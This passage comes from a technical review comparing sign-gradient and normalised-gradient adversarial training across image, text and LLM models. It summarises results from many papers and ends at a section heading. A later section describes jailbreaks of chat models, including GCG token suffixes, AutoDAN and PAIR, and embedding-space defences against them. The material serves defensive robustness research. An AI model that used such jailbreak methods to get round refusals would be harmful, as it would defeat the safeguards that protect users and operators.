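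The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence that the normalised step helps. The difference is 65 fewer errors, which is significant if the two networks share about 60% of their errors, and they may well do so. But the 12.93% figure comes from an earlier publication, and there was no sign-step run, so the result can't show which of the two steps is better.

On MNIST, the sign step with ε = 0.25 is also seven times as long as the normalised step, with an L2 length of 7. For the convolutional network, Lyu and colleagues found that a sign step with ε = 0.1 (length 2.8) worked better than one with ε = 0.25. A shorter sign step might have helped the fully connected network too, so its 0.84% may reflect an unsuitable budget.

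Lyu and colleagues also described their networks as more robust, but they tested this only with Gaussian noise. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, training on normalised steps reduced the error of the fully connected MNIST network from 2.42% to 1.29%. On CIFAR-10 the error fell only from 16.88% to 16.80%. Random noise isn't aimed at the direction in which a network is most vulnerable, so these results are weak evidence of robustness to attacks. They also didn't run the same test on a network trained on sign steps.

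### A better-controlled comparison

Miyato and colleagues compared the two steps on a single fully connected MNIST network, choosing the budget for each on 10,000 validation images. They searched L∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.1 and L2 budgets from 1 to 3. In Euclidean length, the sign steps therefore ranged from 1.4 to 2.8, much the same as the normalised steps. They averaged ten runs for each method, and *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) adds the standard deviations:

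| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| No perturbations | 1.11% ± 0.06 |
| Random direction | 0.84% ± 0.03 |
| Sign step | 0.79% ± 0.03 |
| Normalised step | 0.71% ± 0.03 |

With ten runs each, differences between seeds are very unlikely to explain the gap of 0.08 points. However, the gap is only eight errors on one set of test digits and could differ on new digits. This is reasonable evidence that the normalised step has a small advantage on MNIST, and much better evidence than the figures of Lyu and colleagues.

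Random perturbations improved accuracy about two thirds as much as the normalised step did, although their budgets were larger, from 5 to 15. The exact direction therefore seems to matter less for clean accuracy than for robustness, where random noise had hardly helped the maxout networks. On CIFAR-10, *Virtual Adversarial Training* reports an error of 6.67% without perturbations, 6.30% with random ones and 5.81% with a normalised step that needs no labels. It includes no sign-step run on that dataset.

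These results seem to contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier remark that adding the scaled gradient regularised much less well than the sign step. They suspected that such perturbations are easier to resist, but gave no error rates. They also didn't specify whether they rescaled every gradient to a fixed length. If they used a fixed multiple of each gradient, the perturbations would have shrunk as the network became more confident in its predictions.

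They also differed in differentiating through the perturbation. Miyato and colleagues tried this with their label-free method and found that the derivative of the perturbation with respect to the weights was volatile. Including it prevented effective regularisation, and test results were better when they ignored it. The disagreement may therefore come from differentiating through the perturbation rather than from its direction. None of these studies trained the same network on normalised steps with and without that derivative, which would settle the question.

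### Why overfitting matters

Adversarial training improves accuracy more when the model overfits more. It lowered the error of the small maxout network by 0.10 percentage points and that of the larger, overfitted one by about 0.36, although the new stopping rule may account for part of the second figure. Miyato and colleagues also tested it on two artificial datasets, each with only 16 training points in 100 dimensions. Adversarial training found a sensible boundary between the classes on both datasets, dropout on one, and L2 weight decay on neither.

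Some overfitted networks gain little from sign-step training. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2018) trained a two-layer network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images without dropout or data augmentation. Sign-step training raised its accuracy only from 39.5% to 40.5%, while perturbing the hidden layers with gradient signs saved from the previous batch raised it to 43.3%. This may be because, in their measurements, sign-step training made the network less sensitive in every direction, including those to which it had responded most, whereas the layerwise method mainly suppressed the weaker responses.

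A linear classifier shows how the best budget depends on the amount of data. Suppose that an input feature takes the values +1 and −1 at random, independently of the label. Over n training examples, its average agreement with the label will still typically be about 1/√n in size by chance. Ordinary training gives weight to this chance agreement, but sign-step training gives no weight to a feature whose agreement is below ε, so a budget slightly above 1/√n removes most features that agree with the label only by chance. That budget is about 0.1 with 100 examples and about 0.01 with 10,000. A larger budget also removes features that weakly predict the label, which reduces accuracy on new data.

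*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) recommends the same scaling for models trained on perturbations of their internal features. It advises shrinking the budget in proportion to 1/√n for clean accuracy, but for robustness it is often better to set the budget according to the expected attack. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) finds that small and moderate budgets reduce the error on clean data when parameters outnumber training examples. As the number of examples grows beyond the number of parameters, this benefit fades and clean error starts to rise at smaller budgets.

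### When the benefit becomes a cost

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) observed this change in neural networks in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They trained networks on subsets of different sizes, using PGD with an L2 budget for adversarial training. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST and less so on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. With more images the advantage shrank, and eventually the ordinarily trained network was more accurate.

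On the full training sets, clean accuracy depended on the budget as follows:

| Dataset and L2 budget | Ordinary training | Half clean, half perturbed | Perturbed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 99.31% | 99.35% | 99.41% |
| MNIST, 1.5 | 99.31% | 99.29% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, 2.5 | 99.31% | 99.12% | 97.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 92.20% | 92.04% | 91.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.31 | 92.20% | 88.95% | 88.38% |
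| CIFAR-10, 1.25 | 92.20% | 81.74% | 75.75% |

At the smallest MNIST budget, the gain is only ten more test digits classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, even a budget of 0.08 brought no gain. Mixing clean images into the training data, as Kurakin and colleagues had done on ImageNet, reduces the loss in test accuracy but doesn't remove it, and usually lowers robust accuracy by a similar amount.

Differences in method may explain the apparent conflict between the CIFAR-10 results and the improvement that Lyu and colleagues obtained at a budget of about 2. They took only one step, whereas PGD finds more damaging perturbations in the same ball. They also followed the maxout training procedure, so they probably preprocessed the images before perturbing them. In that case, a length of 2 would not be a distance between ordinary pixel values.

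Tsipras and colleagues also found that training with an L2 budget can give lower clean accuracy than training with an L∞ budget that allows longer perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 1.74, and training with it gave a clean accuracy of 79.6%, compared with 75.8% for an L2 budget of 1.25. On MNIST, an L∞ budget of 0.1 allows a length of up to 2.8 and gave 99.36%, while an L2 budget of 2.5 gave 97.79%. An L2 attacker can concentrate the same length in fewer pixels, which makes the training problem harder.

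### Whether more data would remove the cost

Tsipras and colleagues argue that some of the loss in accuracy would remain even with unlimited data. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. One feature agrees with y 95% of the time, and each of d other features is only weakly correlated with it. These weak features are normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. If η = 3/√d, the expected value of their average is three of the average's standard deviations from zero on the correct side, and a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time.

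An L∞ attacker with ε = 2η can shift every weak feature to the wrong side. The average is then three standard deviations from zero in the wrong direction, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. Adversarial training instead produces a classifier that relies on the single strong feature, and its clean and robust accuracy are both 95%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 99% on this data has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

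The example depends on the norm. An L2 attacker with a budget of 1 can move the average by only one standard deviation, so the weak features still give an accuracy of 97.7%. The same budget is enough to reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0. Under L2, relying on many weak features is therefore both accurate and robust. Since L2 adversarial training still lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, the example can't fully explain the loss.

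*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) attributes the drop in test accuracy to limited data. It compares two CIFAR-10 networks that both classify all their training images correctly. Test accuracy is 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so the drop isn't simply a failure to fit the training data. The paper also constructs a problem in which one classifier is best for both clean and robust accuracy, and shows that adversarial training can still need more examples to reach high clean accuracy.

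More training examples don't always help, though. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies two overlapping normal distributions with a linear loss. With a weak attacker, more data reduce the error on clean inputs. With a medium-strength attacker, this error falls, rises and falls again as data are added, and with a strong attacker it rises almost from the start. A linear loss is a considerable simplification, but the result makes it unsafe to assume that a larger dataset will make up for the accuracy lost by training with a large perturbation budget.

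### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The maxout results are now mainly of historical interest. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in a recent comparison by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, has an error rate of 0.5%, compared with the 12.28% of Lyu and colleagues. Bunzel collected 186 adversarially trained models and compared nearly all of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture:

| Dataset and budget | Average change in clean accuracy |
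|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | −7.6 points |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | −17.5 points |

Only two models did better than their counterparts, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain comes from a comparison between architectures that match only approximately. Where the match was exact, every CIFAR-10 model with an L2 budget lost at least 0.84 points. However, these comparisons measure the accuracy lost by defending against attacks, and their budgets are too large to rule out a benefit from training with smaller perturbations.

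Work with smaller budgets doesn't show one either. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), CIFAR-10 accuracy after seven-step PGD training falls from 88.3% with an L∞ budget of 2/255 to 86.4% at 4/255, 80.6% at 8/255 and 60.2% at 16/255. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) mixes clean images with images perturbed by up to 8/255. Doubling the relative weight of the clean images raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.1% to 92.8%, and that of a larger Wide ResNet from 94.2% to 94.6%. Ordinarily trained versions of these networks reach 93.0% and 96.0% in Bunzel's comparison, though with different training procedures.

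*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports no visible drop in test accuracy on MNIST. All four of its models exceed 99.4%, which leaves too little room for improvement to tell whether adversarial training helped. None of these recent image studies isolates the effect of a single normalised step with a small, tuned perturbation size, so a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point on photographs remains possible.

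The clearest recent improvement is in sound classification. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) trains ConvNeXt, a network originally designed for images, to identify birds from recordings. Adversarial training with a medium perturbation budget raised its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks the correct species, from 0.47 to 0.56 on unmodified validation recordings. The budget was chosen using those same recordings, so the result may be somewhat inflated. The recordings also differ from the training data, so relying on details peculiar to the training set hurts performance more than it would on CIFAR-10, where training and test images come from the same collection.

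## Perturbing word embeddings, with and without labels

Adversarial training has raised clean accuracy more consistently on text than on photographs, but it cannot change the words themselves by a small amount. A language model receives each word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Any two different one-hot vectors are √2 apart, and no point between them represents a word.

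The model's first layer replaces each one-hot vector with the word's embedding. The later layers can process any vector of the same size, even one that matches no word, and the loss has a gradient with respect to each of the vector's entries. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow therefore perturbed the embeddings rather than the words.

### One step for the whole text

Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. They first trained it as a language model, then trained it to classify. For a text of T words with D numbers per embedding, each adversarial training update has five steps:

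1. Join the embeddings end to end into a single vector s with T × D entries.
2. Compute the loss on s and its gradient g with respect to s.
3. Take the normalised step δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, with one length for the whole text.
4. Compute the loss again on s + δ.
5. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the two losses, treating δ as a constant.

Each word's share of the budget is proportional to the length of its gradient. If three words have gradients of length 0.1, 1.2 and 0.5, a budget of 5 moves their embeddings by about 0.4, 4.6 and 1.9. Normalising each word's gradient separately would move all three embeddings equally far, even if the first word had almost no influence on the prediction.

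A budget of 5 worked well on IMDB, a collection of film reviews averaging 239 words. Each embedding has 256 numbers, which the model rescales to a typical size of about 1. The typical length of s is therefore √(239 × 256), or about 247, and the perturbation is about 2% as long. The embeddings of two words picked at random from the text would typically be about 23 apart, so even using the whole budget on one word would rarely turn it into another.

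### Why the embeddings must first be normalised

Pixel values have a fixed range, but embeddings are weights, and training can change their size. Suppose training multiplies every embedding by 100 and divides the next layer's weights by 100. The model's predictions on real text stay the same, but a perturbation of length 5 has a hundredth of its former effect. This reduces the adversarial loss without making the model smoother.

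Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow close this loophole by replacing each embedding vₖ with

v̄ₖ = (vₖ − E(v)) / √Var(v),

where E(v) and Var(v) are the mean and variance of each coordinate over the vocabulary, weighting each word by its frequency in the training texts. Multiplying all the embeddings by a constant leaves v̄ₖ unchanged, so ε keeps its meaning throughout training. The normalisation itself has little effect on accuracy. Without any perturbations, it raised the error rate from 7.33% to 7.39% on IMDB and from 0.87% to 0.90% on DBpedia, where the task is to sort Wikipedia pages into categories.

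In practice a model may not exploit the loophole. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, used the same L2 steps without the normalisation, which had lowered accuracy in their first experiments, and adversarial training still helped. They started from pretrained embeddings, and a few dozen epochs may be too few for these to grow much.

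### Replacing the label with the model's own prediction

The adversarial loss requires the correct label, but unlabelled text is far easier to collect than labelled text. Miyato and colleagues had already removed this requirement for images with virtual adversarial training. This method finds the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction and trains the model to reduce that change.

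The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change:

D(δ) = Σᵢ p(i | x) log [ p(i | x) / p(i | x + δ) ],

where p(i | x) is the probability that the model gives to class i. D is zero when the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. The fast gradient method cannot maximise D directly. D has its minimum at δ = 0, so its gradient there is zero and has no direction to normalise.

The first term that matters is therefore the second-order one,

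D(δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at δ = 0. An eigenvector of H is a direction that H only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Within an L2 ball of radius ε, the maximum of this expression is ½ε²λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue. The best δ has length ε and points along the corresponding eigenvector.

Computing all the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, which is far too slow. Miyato and colleagues instead use power iteration, which starts from a random unit vector d and repeatedly replaces it with Hd/‖Hd‖₂. Each multiplication by H stretches the part of d along each eigenvector by that eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates. They don't need to compute H either. Since the gradient of D is zero at the origin, its value at a tiny displacement ξd is approximately ξHd.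 One iteration gives

δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, where g = ∇D(ξd).

This is the normalised step again, but with the gradient of D computed slightly away from the input. *Virtual Adversarial Training* uses ξ = 10⁻⁶.

The method then adds D(δ) to the ordinary loss for both labelled and unlabelled examples. The weight update treats δ and the prediction on the clean input as constants. Miyato and colleagues got lower test errors this way than when they differentiated through the clean prediction. The extra term takes at most three forward and three backward passes. For small ε, the term's strength depends only on ε² times its coefficient in the total loss, so they fixed the coefficient at 1 and tuned only ε.

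### How the two steps are related

When there are only two classes, H has a simple form. Let p be the probability of the first class and z = log[p/(1 − p)] its log-odds. Then

H = p(1 − p) ∇z ∇zᵀ.

This matrix maps every vector to a multiple of ∇z, so a single power iteration finds the line along ∇z from any start that isn't perpendicular to it. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also a multiple of ∇z. So for a two-class task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the virtual and labelled steps lie on the same line, as far as the second-order approximation holds.

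The labelled and virtual steps can still point in opposite directions. The labelled step always lowers the probability of the correct class, whereas the virtual step's direction depends on its random start, and half the time it makes the model more confident. The second-order formula gives the same divergence for both directions, but the true values differ. If p is 0.9 and the step changes the log-odds by 1, the divergence is 0.059 when the step moves p towards 0.5 and 0.035 when it moves p away from 0.5.

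With K classes, H has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so it has at most nine for CIFAR-10, however many pixels the images have. This helps explain why one iteration is usually enough. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with 4,000 labels had an error rate of 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. According to the paper, these results suggest that the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the second, but this may not hold for other data or models.

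### Image results with few labels

With all the MNIST labels, virtual adversarial training had an error rate of 0.64%, compared with 0.71% for the normalised step that uses labels. The benefit is much larger when most of the images have no labels. The first four rows below come from Miyato and colleagues' original paper, which compares the method with training on the labelled images alone. The other rows come from *Virtual Adversarial Training*, which compares it with random perturbations of the same labelled and unlabelled images.

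| Dataset | Labelled images | Comparison | Comparison error | Virtual adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | Labelled images only | 21.98% | 2.33% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | Labelled images only | 7.25% | 1.36% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1,000 | Labelled images only | 43.21% | 24.63% |
| NORB (toy objects) | 1,000 | Labelled images only | 20.00% | 9.88% |
| MNIST | 100 | Random perturbations | 6.81% | 1.36% |
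| MNIST | 1,000 | Random perturbations | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| SVHN, convolutional network | 1,000 | Random perturbations | 8.41% | 6.83% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 4,000 | Random perturbations | 18.56% | 14.87% |

Random perturbations do nearly as well as virtual adversarial ones with 1,000 labelled digits but much worse with 100, possibly because they make the weight updates noisier. *Virtual Adversarial Training* tested this explanation on fully labelled MNIST by averaging nine random perturbations per update, which reduced the noise early in training to about the level of the virtual method. The random method still did worse, so the direction of the perturbation itself matters.

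The small label counts exclude the labels used for tuning. In the 2015 MNIST experiments, Miyato and colleagues chose ε on another 1,000 labelled digits, ten times as many as in the smallest labelled training set. Ladder networks, which also learn to reconstruct noisy inputs, did better on MNIST at the time, with an error rate of 1.06% using 100 labels.

On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget that gave the best validation accuracy left the images "on the verge of total corruption", which is acceptable for a regulariser. Adding a penalty on undecided predictions to the method lowered a larger network's CIFAR-10 error from 14.18% to 13.15%, and also training on shifted and mirrored images lowered it to 10.55%.

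### Text results

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow applied both methods to word embeddings on five datasets. Their baseline had the same pretraining and used dropout on the embeddings. The test error rates were:

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
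| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short review snippets) | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia categories) | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |

On IMDB, randomly perturbing the labelled reviews gave a test error of 7.20%, so noise produced only a small part of the adversarial method's improvement. On the 25,000 test reviews, adversarial training made about 295 fewer errors than the baseline, far more than chance would explain. The virtual method made only 75 fewer errors than the adversarial one, so its advantage is less certain.

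That lead also reflects extra data, because the virtual method used 50,000 unlabelled reviews in addition to the 25,000 labelled ones. Random perturbations of both sets had already brought the error down to 6.78%. Sachan and colleagues separated the effect of the method from that of the extra data, using a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions. When they trained it on only the labelled reviews, the error was 6.43% with ordinary training, 5.96% with the adversarial loss and 5.98% with the virtual one. The last two errors are close, as one would expect if the two steps lie on the same line.

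Adding unlabelled reviews lowered the virtual method's error to 5.52%, and a penalty on undecided predictions lowered it further to 4.47%. Combining all the losses gave 4.32%. The unlabelled reviews included the test reviews without their labels, so the error on new reviews might be somewhat higher. The combined method took about 15 hours to train, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary training.

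### When unlabelled text does harm

On Rotten Tomatoes, the virtual loss alone gave an error rate of 19.1%, worse than the baseline's 17.9%. The difference is about 13 snippets per test set, averaged over five random divisions of the data, so it is only suggestive.

The labelled training set had only 9,596 snippets, averaging 20 words each. The unlabelled texts were nearly eight million Amazon reviews. Each update used 64 examples for the supervised loss and 512 for the virtual loss. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow suspect that the virtual loss overwhelmed the supervised one, so that the model learned to make stable predictions at the expense of accuracy. The virtual loss is zero for a classifier that gives the same prediction for every text.

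The amount of unlabelled text can't be the whole explanation. RCV1 had 668,640 unlabelled articles and only 15,564 labelled ones, yet the virtual loss helped a little there. RCV1 articles are longer than the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, and the labelled and unlabelled ones come from the same news archive, whereas the Amazon reviews come from a different website than the snippets. On IMDB, however, Sachan and colleagues found that the error stopped falling once there were as many unlabelled reviews as labelled ones, and rose sharply when they added more.

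Adding the labelled adversarial loss solved the problem on Rotten Tomatoes. The combination had the lowest error of the four versions, 16.6%.

### The neighbours of "good" and "bad"

Perturbing the embeddings also changed which words had similar embeddings. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict words from their context. This gives "good" and "bad" similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts, but a sentiment classifier has to distinguish them.

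"Bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" in the IMDB baseline, sixth after training with random perturbations, 19th after adversarial training and 21st after virtual adversarial training. The cosine distance between the two words rose from 0.36 in the baseline to 0.46 with both adversarial methods, where 0 means their embeddings point the same way and 1 means they are perpendicular. "Good" fell from fourth to 36th among the neighbours of "bad". Virtual adversarial training also separated words of different strength, moving "good" from third to 15th among the neighbours of "great".

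Training on labels can push words with opposite meanings apart, and adversarial training strengthens this effect. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow plausibly explain that adversarial training separates these words by preventing a small change from reversing the meaning of a sentence. Sachan and colleagues saw a similar separation without any perturbations. In their pretrained embeddings, "bad" was the ninth-nearest neighbour of "good", and ordinary training on the review labels removed it from the top ten.

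None of these experiments involved an attacker, and Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow offer the method only as regularisation, not as a defence.

### Fine-tuning pretrained language models

By 2019 most researchers had replaced LSTMs with transformers such as BERT and RoBERTa. They pretrained these models on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned them on a particular task, often with only a few thousand examples. The models often overfit during fine-tuning, so this was a natural stage to apply adversarial regularisation.

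*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) starts from a small random perturbation and then proceeds like L2 PGD, taking several normalised steps instead of one. It measures the perturbation's L2 norm over the whole sequence, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow did, but does not normalise the embeddings.

The backward pass that computes g can also produce the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB collects these weight gradients at every step, averages them and updates the weights once. With K steps, the model trains on K versions of each text, from the random start up to the perturbation after K − 1 steps. The algorithm computes one more perturbation but doesn't train on it. With K = 1, FreeLB would therefore train only on text with random noise added.

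Dropout would otherwise change the network slightly at each attack step, so Zhu and colleagues kept the same units switched off throughout an update. This raised RoBERTa's median accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1% on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 85.6%.

On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by 2.5 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, but by only about 0.4 on MNLI, a similar task with 393,000. This fits the pattern in image classification, where adversarial training helps most when data are scarce. Results on small tasks also vary between runs. RTE accuracy had a standard deviation of more than a point, so FreeLB's lead over ordinary PGD training on that task, about 0.7 points, could easily be chance.

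Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attack strictly stronger than an attack on the text because it can make changes that no choice of words can. It would be strictly stronger only if its budget also allowed every word substitution. A small ball around a word's embedding usually contains no other word, so robustness within the ball doesn't guarantee robustness to substitutions.

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) penalises changes in the model's own predictions, as virtual adversarial training does, but uses an L∞ ball instead of an L2 ball. It sums the KL divergences in both directions so that neither prediction serves as the reference. The gradient is still zero at the clean input, so SMART adds a little Gaussian noise before taking one "fast grad. L∞" step along the gradient divided by its largest absolute entry.

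In practice this is close to the sign step, because the step size is 10⁻³ and the budget ε is only 10⁻⁵. If a coordinate's derivative is more than a few per cent of the largest one, its step exceeds the budget and is clipped to exactly ±ε.

SMART raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE and from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI. It also includes a second penalty, which discourages each update from changing the model's predictions too much. Jiang and colleagues tested the two parts separately:

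| BERT fine-tuning | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 84.5% |
| Penalty on large updates only | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial penalty only | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Both | 71.2% | 85.6% |

On RTE, either part alone achieves nearly the whole gain, so the perturbation isn't essential there. On MNLI, the perturbation accounts for most of the gain. SMART did better than FreeLB on six of eight GLUE tasks with RoBERTa, but the two methods differ in norm, loss and number of steps, so these results can't show which norm is better.

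Jiang and colleagues also tested SMART on ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead language models. SMART raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. This is modest evidence that smoothing a model's predictions around its word embeddings can help with difficult real text too.

### Embedding perturbations as a defence

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets round the refusal. The direct way to apply adversarial training is to generate jailbreaks during training, but searching through combinations of tokens (words or parts of words) is slow. The best-known search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), appends tokens to the request and needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for a single attack.

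Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the token search with ten small steps in embedding space. The targeted attack moves the embeddings of a harmful request to make a particular harmful answer more likely. Training on the perturbed embeddings then makes a refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. A further loss on ordinary conversations keeps the model useful. They call this method CAT. A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because its loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

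Unlike Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, Xhonneux and colleagues give each token its own L2 limit, between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, so an attack can't concentrate the whole perturbation on one important word. They give the update as a step along the sign of the gradient, even though the limit is in L2. They train only small added matrices in the model's linear layers, which should prevent the model from weakening the attack by enlarging its embeddings.

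An attacker who types text can't apply these perturbations, so the defence works only if robustness to them carries over to real prompts. The small balls around the original embeddings don't cover those prompts, because a suffix adds tokens and a rewritten request replaces many tokens.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that it does carry over. Both versions made models with 2 to 7 billion parameters much more robust to GCG and to two other attacks, AutoDAN and PAIR, which produce more varied prompts. In some cases no attack succeeded. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier defence that trained on GCG suffixes, and the resulting models refused fewer harmless requests. However, the robustness tests used only 40 harmful requests, so even where no attack succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

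*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for the transfer. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer that receives input-output examples from a linear rule and must predict the output for a new input. During training, an attacker shifts each example's embedding by at most ε in the L2 norm, while at test time the attacker changes the last few inputs before the model embeds them. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the test error that falls as the training limit ε grows.

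The limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The limit is lowest when these values are neither very large nor very small. A large singular value turns a small change in the input into a large change in the embedding, which may exceed the training budget. If a singular value is small, a perturbation within the budget can obscure differences between inputs. The problem with large values is a version of the loophole that Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow closed by normalising the embeddings.

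Fu and Wang therefore add to CAT a penalty on the variance of the singular values. On six language models and six jailbreak attacks, the penalty gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness. The proof is weaker evidence about real systems, because it assumes a linear model and an attacker who makes small changes to real-valued inputs instead of choosing words.

Another approach is to include some real prompts in training. MixAT, a method from 2025, combines embedding perturbations with token attacks and takes about as long to train as CAT, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).

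### Perturbing hidden states

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper into the network and perturbs hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. If f(x) is the hidden state at the chosen layer and h is the rest of the network, the version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) solves

minimise over θ, maximise over ‖δ‖₂ < 6: J(h(f(x) + δ), y) − J(h(f(x) + δ), ỹ),

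where y is a harmless answer and ỹ a harmful one. The attacker tries to make the harmful answer more likely than the harmless one, and training does the opposite.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses the method to stop language models from leaking information, and adds a penalty that keeps their outputs close to those of the original model. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation needed by using a surrogate model in the attack and training only a low-rank change to the hidden states of the full model.

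All these defences measure their budgets in L2, and they all take several steps:

| Work | What the attack perturbs | L2 budget | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | Embedding of each token | 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, per token | Sign of the gradient, 10 steps |
| Fu and Wang | Embedding of each token | ε per token | PGD |
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Embeddings and hidden states at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 | PGD, 16 steps, learning rate 0.001 |
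| *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* | Hidden states of the last 20 tokens at one layer, in its standard version | ε | PGD |
| *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | Hidden states at four depths | 2.0 | PGD, 8 steps, learning rate 0.001 |

The budgets of 6.0 and 2.0 are upper limits, so the attacks may move the embeddings less far than that. If the learning rate of 0.001 were the length of a normalised step, 16 steps would cover at most 0.016, and the limit of 6.0 would never matter. The learning rate presumably multiplies the raw gradient or the output of an adaptive optimiser, in which case the distance also depends on the model and the number of tokens.

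Hidden states also bring back the problem of scale. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, training can change layers that come before the perturbed ones, so the model could learn to produce larger hidden states. A perturbation of length 6 would then matter less. Fine-tuning lasts only 500 steps, which may be too short for this to happen, but measuring the length of the hidden states before and after training would show whether they grew.

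## How well models trained with each step resist attack

Few experiments compare the normalised step with the sign step for adversarial training. In the most direct comparison, from 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained the same ImageNet classifier on seven kinds of single-step attack and two kinds of random noise.

### The ImageNet comparison

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 classifier in batches of 32 images. They replaced half of each batch with perturbed versions and gave each perturbed image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. Networks trained with a fixed ε had become robust only to that ε, so the researchers drew a new value for every image. The values ranged from 0 to 16 on a 0 to 255 pixel scale and averaged about 6.

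The table gives the accuracy on 50,000 validation images after 90,000 updates. The last column names the single-step attack used in the test.

| Perturbation in training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Test attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% | FGSM |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% | FGSM |
| Sign step away from the predicted class | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% | FGSM |
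| Sign step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% | FGSM |
| Normalised step | 76.8% | 44.0% | 26.4% | 22.5% | Least likely class |
| Fast grad. L∞ | 75.6% | 52.2% | 30.9% | 25.0% | Least likely class |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% | FGSM |

The following results are not directly comparable across networks. At ε = 16, the network trained on normalised steps classifies 22.5% of images correctly, compared with 72.2% for the network trained on sign steps towards the least likely class and 83.2% for the network trained on FGSM. Training on normalised steps seems to give worse results than no adversarial training.

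### Leaked labels and a change of attack

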